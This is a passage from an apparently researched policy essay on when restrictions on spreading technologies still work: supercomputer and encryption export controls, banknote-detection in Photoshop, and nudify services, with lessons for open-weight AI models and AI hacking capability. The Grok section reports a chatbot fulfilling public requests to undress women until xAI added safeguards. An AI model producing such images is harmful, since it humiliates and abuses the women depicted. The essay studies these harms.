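In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO also doubted the lower bound set by Goodman and colleagues. It criticised their study for calling machines uncontrollable without evidence and without estimating what control would cost. Companies' estimates of how many machines were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer beyond the limit.

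GAO then applied the legal definition of foreign availability and found instead that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restrictions. This was because Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to America's, and Russian, Chinese and Indian machines were believed to be limited.

Both findings could be correct, because the legal test counts only foreign suppliers, while the lower bound also counts American machines that get past the controls. For example, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers, and an IBM subsidiary was fined $8.5 million over the case. One case cannot show that such leaks were too common to control.

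The larger gap was in estimating harm. The government had asked for an assessment of how hostile countries could use the computers, but Goodman and colleagues said the data were too poor to make one. Officials raised the thresholds in 1996 without a threat assessment of their own. Two and a half years later, the Energy Department completed a study of nuclear uses. It concluded that the computers could help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, whereas a new nuclear state could design its simple weapons on personal computers. Of the quantities in the break-even calculation, the government had estimated the share of exports a control would stop but not the expected harm. A control that stops only a tenth of such exports may still be worth keeping if that tenth would have gone to China's weapons designers.

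The evidence was no better in 2002. The president's report to Congress justified the 190,000 threshold by predicting that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available early that year, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not carried out a foreign availability assessment, the law's procedure for checking such claims, because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

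Governments also made the opposite mistake of keeping controls too long. Goodman and colleagues complained that officials had put off earlier reviews until industry pressure became intense, leaving obsolete thresholds in force. A fixed review date would have helped with both problems if the review required evidence. Defining the key terms would also have helped with both, since McLoughlin and Fergusson note that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

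By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all wanted to abandon Mtops, the measure of computer performance used in export controls. The think tank thought no measure would work and wanted to end the controls themselves. The governments that coordinate such controls adopted a new measure in December 2005.

### Applying the tests to AI models

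Three of the four foreign-availability criteria become easy to meet when a foreign company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download the file, the supplier is abroad, and the file can be copied perfectly any number of times. The quantity criterion helped keep controls on computers in place when foreign producers were too small to supply enough of them, but it no longer matters for a file that anyone can copy.

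The decision then depends on comparable quality, which is judged by the purpose of the control. Kimi K3 scored close to the best closed models on a general index, but it never took control of a target in NIST's exploit test. It was therefore not comparable if the control was meant to limit how many people can build exploits.

Other parts of the procedure fit AI badly. A four-month decision is slow when open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months at hacking. Negotiations during a presidential override might persuade another government to stop future releases, but they could not recall weights that people already have. The test also concerns availability to a country, while most fears about misuse are about particular groups within one. A state may be able to run a model that needs a rack of data-centre chips when a novice cannot. And weights published by an American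 company might not count as a foreign source, although they would weaken a control as much as foreign weights would.

The two-bound method handles that last case better. For AI, the lower bound would be the most capable model that attackers can't be stopped from using, whatever its source. The upper bound would be the least capable model that makes possible some serious harm that lower-bound models don't. Both can move quickly. A new open-weight release raises the lower bound, while better tools and instructions reduce the upper bound by letting attackers do the same harm with a weaker model, just as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given military task.

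The history of Mtops is a reason not to place these bounds on a single scale, such as a general index or the amount of computing used in training. Goodman and colleagues suggested keeping a list of important tasks instead, and deleting each one once somebody showed that machines whose export could not be controlled could do it at comparable cost. They thought those who wanted looser controls could reasonably bear some of the burden of proof. An equivalent list for AI might include taking over a well-defended company network without human help. Officials would delete that task once an open-weight model had done it at a price attackers would pay.

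Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the hosted service, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Another is the supply of chips, since hardware is the part of AI that most resembles the computers of the 1990s. Cremean expects software controls to have limited effect and chip controls to bring marginal short-term benefits that the damage to American industry might outweigh.

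Chip controls seem to have the best chance of restricting the training of frontier models, which requires a great many chips in constant communication. Such clusters are hard to assemble unnoticed. Running copies of a finished model against many separate targets doesn't require a cluster, because the work can be split among scattered servers. Even those servers are needed only temporarily, because models that run on one gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag also holds for dangerous skills, the hardware needed to run a large model may delay attackers by only a few months after its weights are published.

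## Encryption: how the United States gave up most export limits

In the 1990s an American company needed a licence to sell strong encryption to most foreign customers, just as it did for powerful computers. Since January 2000 it has usually needed only a technical review. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the episode in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as a reason not to turn automatically to extraordinary restrictions on AI. The precedent is useful, but the supply of encryption from foreign companies was only one of several pressures on the government to relax the controls, and the controls were still slowing the use of encryption when experts advised relaxing them.

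Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of 1s and 0s, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try. In January 1999 the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and a worldwide network of computers together tested 240 billion keys a second (EFF 1999). At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about five seconds, and trying every 56-bit key would take about three and a half days. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 45 billion billion years.

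The government wanted to contain the ability to keep secrets from American intelligence agencies and police. Foreign governments, criminals and terrorists could use it, but so could banks and online shoppers.

### Published research and free software

Until the 1970s, the most advanced cryptographic techniques in the United States were classified, and knowledge of the subject was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The RSA method, another form of this *public-key* cryptography, followed in 1977. That year the government also adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit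 key and a published design.

Once strong encryption methods had been published, export controls could no longer keep foreigners from learning how they worked. The controls could still affect what foreigners bought, because turning a published method into a reliable product takes skill and money. The National Research Council also concluded that controls can slow the spread of products but not of knowledge.

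Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, narrowed that gap in 1991 by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years for possible export violations and dropped the case without charges in January 1996, by which time nobody could have recalled the program. The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 officials allowed a textbook containing complete encryption programs to be exported without a licence but required one for the same programs on a diskette.

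After PGP's release, the controls could do little to keep encryption from a determined terrorist with some technical skill, but they could still considerably limit its use by everyone else. The National Research Council thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download such programs, but that people used them less than encryption built into ordinary software because separate programs were less convenient. This mattered to the NSA, which depended on picking useful messages out of a great mass of unencrypted traffic.

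In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly. Under a system called *key escrow*, two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key for investigators with legal authority. Few people outside government bought the chip. Officials acknowledged that escrow was not meant to deal with every criminal use of encryption, and the National Research Council later pointed out that those with the most to hide would be motivated to avoid it. Ordinary businesses had little reason to want a backup key for their phone calls. Clipper's failure is evidence that customers disliked the product, but it provides little evidence about whether criminals or foreign governments already had something better.

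### What the controls still prevented in 1996

Since 1992, companies had been able to export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The public keys that protected those keys could have up to 512 bits, because attackers have mathematical shortcuts for finding public keys and so they have to be longer. An encryption policy committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in the same time with a single $83,000 computer.

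The National Research Council's committee, thirteen of whose sixteen members had security clearances, examined whether the controls worked. Critics pointed to a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems that had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee was less impressed by the foreign ones. Using only brochures and manuals, it found a British product that accepted a single character as a key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. It added that American products were not necessarily more secure.

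The better evidence concerned general-purpose software, which people already used for other work. A government study had found no foreign software of this kind with encryption built in, and American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. The committee therefore concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption abroad. But few people used encryption even in the United States, where no law restricted it, so users' lack of interest probably explains some of the apparent effect.

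The export controls also affected some targets more than others. Major powers built their own encryption, which American rules could not restrict. Smaller governments and companies were more likely to buy it, so the controls limited them more. A count of foreign products could not have shown this difference.

The controls did harm even where they worked. Supporting separate domestic and foreign versions cost money, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone. Netscape offered Americans a stronger browser in shops, but far more of them used the 40-bit version because they could download it. One multinational company told the committee that intruders had apparently copied papers and computer files at a customer support office in China, where export rules had hampered its use of file encryption. Another had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate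 with its foreign offices.

The committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export but keeping some controls on stronger products for the time being, partly to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. It thought widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It believed the existing restriction was still partly effective, but judged that the benefits of relaxing it outweighed what the restriction still achieved. The Clinton administration was unenthusiastic, and American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reports that Vice President Al Gore made looser controls conditional on industry accepting key escrow.

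### From the 1996 order to the 2000 rule

In November 1996 President Clinton prepared to move commercial encryption from the list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. That would normally have subjected encryption to the foreign-availability procedure, which can force the government to lift a control. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) exempted encryption from the procedure. He determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information. The commerce secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to act on what he found.

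Clinton's first claim was defensible. If most foreign customers use whatever encryption comes with their American software, weakening it can keep their messages readable even though better products exist. The second claim removed the means of checking the first, because after the order a company had no way to compel officials to respond to even excellent evidence of foreign supply. The order is therefore evidence of how much the administration wanted to keep the controls, but not of how well they worked.

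The government also allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years if companies promised to develop versions from which investigators could recover the keys. EFF set out to show how little protection 56 bits gave. In under a year and for less than $250,000, it built a machine that tried DES keys on custom chips. EFF reported that in July 1998 the machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days.

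The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and would have needed nine and a half days to try them all. EFF was fairly lucky to find the right one after trying a quarter of them. The machine was more than 100,000 times as fast as the student's computer and cost about three times as much, though the two attacked different ciphers. Two years before EFF, a nonprofit, broke DES, the National Research Council had expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations would be able to break it.

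EFF's machine showed that an attacker with a modest budget could break encryption at the permitted level, which meant the controls harmed honest users more than officials had acknowledged. It provided no evidence that foreigners had stronger encryption. Later that year the government let companies export 56-bit products without the promise about key recovery, but EFF had already shown why customers should want stronger encryption.

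Meanwhile, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the controls in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal judge held that source code is a form of speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. A panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. It had faced a real risk of losing, although the courts never settled the question for the whole country.

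A month after the panel's ruling, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 foreign countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Most of the new information came from web searches, and the survey did not measure how many people used the products.

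Individual companies were stronger evidence than the total. Hoffman and colleagues cite a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German firm that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. It won half of the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that sent a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so foreign customers could keep an American browser and buy stronger encryption from a non-American company.

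A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing would have let American companies export strong encryption immediately whenever foreign products were equally strong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a Senate committee approved the bill, but it went no further. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would simplify the controls itself.

The United States published the new rule on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), three requirements remained: product review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

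### Which pressures were evidence of diffusion

The administration acted within months of the Bernstein ruling and the survey of foreign products, while bills were before Congress, so the dates can't show which pressure mattered most. But the ruling, the survey and the bills were different kinds of evidence.

| Pressure | Main evidence | Evidence of diffusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | 805 foreign products; add-ons that strengthened American browsers | Yes, although nobody counted the users |
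| Commercial cost | Business lost to Brokat; licensing delays | Only where customers bought an equivalent abroad |
| Court rulings | Judges treated source code as speech | No |
| Defenders' needs | Weak encryption in American products; EFF's machine | No, but it raised the cost of the controls |

Only the purchase of a comparable foreign product shows both that the export control had a cost and that it failed to keep encryption from that buyer. A company that dropped a product because licensing took too long suffered a loss, but its foreign customers might have gone without encryption. A court could have ruled for Bernstein even if no other country had encryption.

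The rule's exceptions suggest that the government considered the effects of restricting sales as well as whether buyers could get encryption elsewhere. Sales to foreign governments could still need a licence, even though those governments were among the buyers best able to make their own encryption. If the United States had considered only how widely encryption had spread, it might have freed those sales first. But a hostile army's secrets were more valuable to American intelligence than an online shopper's, and restricting sales to armies did much less harm to ordinary commerce.

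### Export-grade encryption in 2015

To sell one product everywhere, software companies had built a second, weaker mode, called *export-grade* encryption, into the programs that secure web traffic. The law stopped requiring it in 2000, but many servers kept accepting it.

In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection, for example on a public wireless network, could force a vulnerable browser and server to use an export-grade key of at most 512 bits. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that on 3 March, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted such keys, as did 26.3% of all secure web servers and 9.6% of those at the million most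 popular domain names.

Repairs soon cut the first figure to 6.5%, but the share among popular domains fell only to 8.5%. On 10 March, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade keys.

Two months after FREAK, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It was a similar attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. That method uses a large prime number, and many servers used the same one, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it. After a week of preparation for a single 512-bit prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. They found that 82% of vulnerable servers shared one prime, which left connections to 7% of the million most popular websites open to attack.

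These percentages measure exposure, not harm. Nobody knows how many people criminals or spies attacked this way, and FREAK also needed a faulty browser. The length of the controls was only one cause of the exposure. Programmers had fifteen years to remove the old code, and requiring a weakened mode even briefly would have created some risk. But each extra year of controls put the weak mode into more products, and lifting the rule did not remove it. A government that ends such a restriction also needs a plan for removing the weakened versions it required.

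### What intelligence agencies and police gained from the delay

The strongest argument for the controls is that they delayed a loss of intelligence that was going to happen anyway. Officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline. In the meantime, much of the world's traffic remained unencrypted. The licensing process also gave the government detailed knowledge of American products before they were exported. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) thought the controls might well have slowed sales of encryption at home, which would have helped police.

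Outsiders can't put a value on these gains, because the agencies keep their successes secret. A single intercepted plan for an attack might have been worth more than years of lost software sales. The committee members with security clearances thought that the secret details did not change the broad policy argument. Their judgment deserves some weight, but they published no estimate of how much intelligence would be lost if the limits were relaxed.

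The National Research Council's committee expected encryption to spread slowly even if the export controls ended at once, because companies would need time to add it and customers would need time to adopt it. In discussions of AI, such a delay is called an adaptation buffer. The committee recommended using it to develop new technical methods for intelligence agencies and to set up a technical centre to help police with encrypted evidence. It thought such methods would almost certainly help the agencies more than pushing key escrow on a resistant market.

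The agencies found other methods. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards, obtain companies' keys and exploit faults in their products. Adrian and colleagues estimate that a state could break a 1,024-bit prime, twice the export length. They also estimate that breaking one widely shared prime would expose connections to 66% of the servers for virtual private networks, which companies use for remote access. They find that leaked descriptions of the NSA's attacks are consistent with the agency having broken such a prime, but this is an inference.

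Police lost more of their old access than the NSA did, because few local forces can attack encryption as it can. By the 2010s the FBI was warning that it was "going dark", meaning it could no longer read messages and devices even with a court order. In 2016 it tried to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then withdrew when an outside party found a way in. That solved the problem for one phone, but buying a new method for every model is expensive and uncertain.

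### Current demands for access

Governments have largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreign customers, but they still ask for access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the British government reportedly demanded a way to read protected data. The demand resembles key escrow more than an export control, because it concerns what a company must be able to unlock rather than who may have the product. A government might similarly stop trying to keep an AI capability scarce but still require the companies that offer it to keep records or help investigators.

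### Why encryption is a poor guide to more harmful capabilities

Most people who use encryption use it to protect themselves. When a bank adopts it, the bank's customers become safer at once, so the spread of encryption is a large part of the defence. An AI model that finds software flaws can also help defenders, but only after people fix the flaws and install the fixes. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would do very little to protect most people who received them.

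Defenders also had an unusual technical advantage. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try but takes the user very little extra computation, so moving from 56 to 128 bits made it impractical to search by trial and error. Defenders against AI-assisted hacking have no similarly easy change that would protect their systems from better models for decades.

These differences matter even when the evidence of diffusion is the same. Suppose that two restrictions each stop half of $1 billion in yearly harm, and that neither gives defenders useful time. The first applies to a tool like encryption and costs honest users $800 million a year. The second applies to a tool with few good uses and costs them $50 million. The first would have to stop 80% of the harm to be worth keeping, and the second only 5%. The government should therefore lift the first restriction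 now and keep the second until it has lost nine-tenths of its current effect.

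## Image editing and AI-made images: restricting uses after the tool has spread

Export controls on encryption covered whole products. In the 2000s, central banks took a narrower approach to image editing software, leaving it unrestricted except for blocking its use to counterfeit banknotes. Governments are now trying something similar with faked sexual images of real people, years after the tools to make them became available to anyone with an internet connection.

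### Why Photoshop won't open a banknote

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group because colour copiers and scanners threatened to make banknotes easy to forge. Currency News, a trade publication, traces the current anti-copying system to that group. The central banks hide a digital watermark, supplied by the company Digimarc, in a note's artwork. Under agreements with equipment makers, copying machines that detect the watermark stop the job and alert the user.

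Adobe added a check of this kind to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, the program refuses to open detailed images of banknotes, and Adobe included the check at the central banks' request. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the banks gave the code to the industry for free, but confidentiality agreements kept the US central bank from saying how many companies used it.

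The check stops only people whose equipment includes it. A forger can use an old scanner or a different image editor, and a check in open-source software would be easy to delete. A gang with a printing press may not need Photoshop. The check can also hinder lawful work, since some countries allow people to reproduce banknotes for certain purposes, and some designers complained about this.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes society's overall losses from counterfeiting as generally limited. This is weak evidence that the software check works, because central banks also protect notes through their design and teach the public to recognise forgeries. Separating these effects would require knowing how many seized forgeries came from ordinary scanners and printers before and after the check was introduced. But the check inconveniences honest users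 so little that it would be worth keeping even if it stopped only a small share of forgeries. The central banks have renewed Digimarc's contract until the end of 2029.

Banknotes are unusually easy to protect by having image editors detect and refuse them. The central bank designs the notes, so it can put a watermark in every new one and change the design when forgers catch up. Few people have a good reason to copy a note. A forged note also does damage only when somebody accepts it as real, so a shopkeeper who checks carefully is safe. A photograph of a classmate has no watermark for the software to find, and an image editor can't refuse to open every picture of a person. A faked nude can humiliate its subject even when everyone who sees it knows it's fake.

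### From face-swapping to a single photograph

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Making one required many pictures of the victim, a good graphics card and some technical skill. Once other people had the code, nobody could stop the method from spreading, but websites could still refuse to host the results. Reddit banned such videos in early 2018, but MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to them, stayed open until 2025.

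DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, let people with little skill turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of such services by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, notes that the app worked only on female bodies because it was trained only on pictures of them. A single developer could have prevented the harm from this app by not releasing it. The developer withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but people who already had copies kept distributing them. Of 31 similar sites the institute examined in May 2025, four still had "deep" in their names in reference to DeepNude.

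In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its training data came from an enormous collection of images scraped from the web, in which researchers later found pornography and some child abuse images. The people who assembled the collection could have removed this material, and Stability AI could have cleaned the data before training. It filtered out most explicit pictures for the second version that November, but anyone could still use the first.

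Users also began to customise the model. With a technique called *low-rank adaptation*, they can train an image model to reproduce a particular person from a few photographs. Since late 2022, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable customised models that reproduce real people, most of them on public marketplaces. Stability AI had no control over these models, but the marketplaces could have refused to host them.

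Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the decisive change to 2023, when girls in at least nine countries found out that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes. Making one now required only a single picture and an internet connection. It was already too late to prevent this by people who could run an image model on their own computers, but most of the classmates probably depended on a website or app that somebody else ran, advertised and took payment for.

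### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 the British charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so analysts were finding them at almost three times the earlier rate. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

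These totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and one offender can make many pictures of the same child. AI-made material is still a small part of the abuse material the charity handles. Even so, extra searching is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443.

Reports from children are a partly separate check. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) covers a confidential helpline for young people who want such images removed. In the first half of 2026, the helpline received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed the imagery met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material in 268 of those cases, up from 221 in all of 2025. The helpline has asked whether imagery is fake only since 2025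 and relies on the child's judgment, so growing awareness may explain part of the rise.

Neither count can show how common the abuse is, because many victims never report it. Surveys of randomly chosen people would measure this better, although they would miss victims who don't know an image of them exists.

Estimates of the market for "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, differ widely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites in March 2026 with a combined average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Its ten busiest sites received about 54 million visits a month that winter, while ten leading sites tracked by Indicator received just over 10 million in October 2025. The two lists contain different sites, and the institute's includes image editors and face-swapping tools that many visitors may use for other things, so the fivefold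 difference doesn't measure market growth. Estimates of growth are reliable only when the same researchers follow the same sites.

### Forty-eight hours to take an image down

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules and explains them in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had to remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. Each violation can cost the platform $53,088.

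This is adaptation, since it doesn't affect who can make an image. Research on the social network X suggests that a legal duty makes a difference. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which X removed AI-made nudes much faster when researchers reported them as copyright violations than when they used X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. Copyright law already exposed X to legal consequences, while the nudity policy was voluntary. The experiment predates the deadline, so it doesn't show how platforms behave now. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to publish their removal figures, which would let others check.

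The law leaves much of the work to victims, who have to find the image, find the form and send a request to every platform involved. Platforms need only look for identical copies, so someone with an image generator can avoid detection by producing a new variation in seconds. Platforms also have 48 hours to remove an image, and it can spread through a school in that time. Feiner (2026), in *America’s dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, warns that government censors could benefit from the law more than victims do.

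The removal rule applies even to nudify services. The FTC sent some of them warning letters objecting that they had no process for requesting removal. A service could comply with that section of the Act by adding one and still continue generating the images.

### Bans on tools and pressure on their suppliers

Britain has gone further. Its Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, criminalises the supply of nudification tools. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, had already been an offence since 6 February. On 1 April, before the Act became law, 163 of the institute's 181 sites were accessible from Britain, and only two of those verified that visitors were adults. Repeating that check would be a simple test of the ban. Many operators are abroad, so British police may need hosting companies and internet providers to enforce it.

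Minnesota also passed a ban on undressing software, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, despises the apps but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Such a ban is harder to write than one on banknote copying, which can describe the forbidden output exactly, because it has to distinguish undressing software from ordinary image editors that can do the same thing. The more of those editors it covers, the more it burdens honest users.

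Another approach is to pressure the companies that nudify services depend on. These companies are *chokepoints* because they provide scarce services that the operators or their customers need. The institute's figures show how visitors reached the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits | Who could block the route |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, by address or bookmark | 52.5% | Hosting companies, domain registrars, internet providers |
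| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% | Those websites |
| Social media | 3.6% | Social media companies |
| Display advertising | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

Removing every advertisement and social media link would directly affect only about 6% of visits to nudify sites. The full effect would probably be larger, because some people who now go straight to a site first heard of it in an advertisement. Search engines look like a better target. All three that the institute tested returned links to nudify apps on the first page of results, whereas six leading chatbots refused to list any.

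Companies have enforced their own rules unevenly. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudify services, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 on its platforms that year. App stores eventually did better. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Each company removed more than two dozen, but IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that a later investigation found new ones. The institute's searches also found many in March, but none when it repeated them in June.

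That is one of the clearest measured effects of any restriction in this field, though it took repeated public embarrassment to achieve. It applies to apps that advertise themselves as nudifiers, but face-swapping and clothes-changing apps can still serve the same purpose, and a search for "undress" won't find them.

Payment firms have a harder task. On some nudify sites, the checkout looks like an ordinary card payment, but an intermediary converts the money into cryptocurrency, which makes it difficult for the card company to identify the merchant. Other services accept Telegram Stars, a currency people buy inside the messaging app Telegram through Apple's or Google's payment systems.

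Pressure on suppliers had not reduced use by late 2025. Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose 4% in the six months to October, despite action by several platforms. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much faster visits might have grown without that action. Pressure on suppliers also doesn't affect people who run open-weight models on their own computers and pay nobody.

### Grok and the effect of convenience

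At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, in public replies to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The institute counted more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to a woman's clothing or appearance between November and 1 April, most of them between the end of December and 11 January.

xAI, which makes Grok, limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. By then the British government was speeding up its ban on creating such images. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. At the peak, users had been making over 100,000 requests a week, so the weekly rate in February was more than 90% lower. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the craze passed. Sexualised images that Grok had made in December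 were still on X in late March.

Nudify services had been cheap and easy to find for more than two years when this happened, so Grok gave people little new capability. But Grok was already in front of millions of people, and its pictures appeared under the victim's own post, where her followers could see them. Many of those who typed a request had probably never looked for a nudify site, although the institute's figures can't show how many. An assessment that considered only new capability would have missed these differences and put Grok's marginal risk close to zero.

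The episode is evidence for keeping safeguards on widely used closed models even after open-weight models can do the same thing. xAI could change Grok for every user at once, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion. xAI's safeguards stopped people who would type one sentence to make an abusive image but might not spend an evening on it, though they didn't stop determined abusers. The people they stopped may account for a large share of the harm.

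### Labels and provenance records

Some governments and companies hope to limit the harm from AI-made images by showing where a picture came from. A *provenance record* is information attached to an image file about which camera or program made it and how it has been edited since. Adobe and Microsoft back the best-known standard, Content Credentials. A digital signature lets viewers detect changes to the record. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. Some AI companies also put an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The watermark survives copying better, but a person running an open-weight model can usually leave it out.

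A missing record is informative only when most genuine photographs have one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 photographs are fakes without records. If 10% of the genuine ones carry a record, 910 photographs have none, and 11% of those are fake. Since 10% of all the photographs are fake, the viewer learns almost nothing from checking. If 95% of the genuine ones carry a record, only 145 photographs have none, and 69% of those are fake. The benefit therefore comes late, after nearly all cameras, phones and websites have adopted the system.

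Provenance records could help a newspaper check a picture from a war or a court assess photographic evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that offenders caught with genuine abuse images now sometimes claim that AI made them. Its analysts often recognise a synthetic image only because they know the victim it depicts. Provenance records are unlikely to help much with such cases, because abusers have no reason to attach them.

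Labels help the victims of faked nudes even less. The institute found that public humiliation was a common motive, and a faked picture can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it's real. If a nudify service marked every image "made with AI", a teenager would be no less humiliated when hers went round her school.

### Who adapted to Photoshop

People who think society will cope with AI-made images often point out that it coped with Photoshop. The comparison has some merit for deception, since Photoshop let many people alter photographs convincingly, and newspapers, courts and ordinary viewers learned that photographs can be faked. But central banks didn't rely on public scepticism alone to prevent counterfeiting. They also changed their banknotes and had the software changed.

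The comparison is much weaker for sexual images. People also made fake nudes with Photoshop, but a convincing one took skill and patience, so few people could make them and each could make only so many. Nobody had designed that limit as a protection, and it disappeared once software did the work. Nudify services now charge as little as $1 a picture and usually give the first few away. What society had learned in the Photoshop years did little to protect the girls whose classmates used these services in 2023. Until then, they had been protected mostly by their classmates' lack of skill with Photoshop.

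People can make the same mistake about any capability that has existed for years without causing a disaster. Low harm may mean that defences work, or only that few people have had the skill to cause it. In the second case, an AI model that supplies the skill can raise the harm sharply, even though experts could already do the same thing.

People who gain nothing from the tools have also had to adapt to them. Women have to search for pictures of themselves and file removal requests. In July 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents that criminals could turn everyday photographs of their children into abuse images. They advised parents to keep such photographs off social media or share them only with private groups.

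## AI hacking in 2026: a restricted capability becomes downloadable

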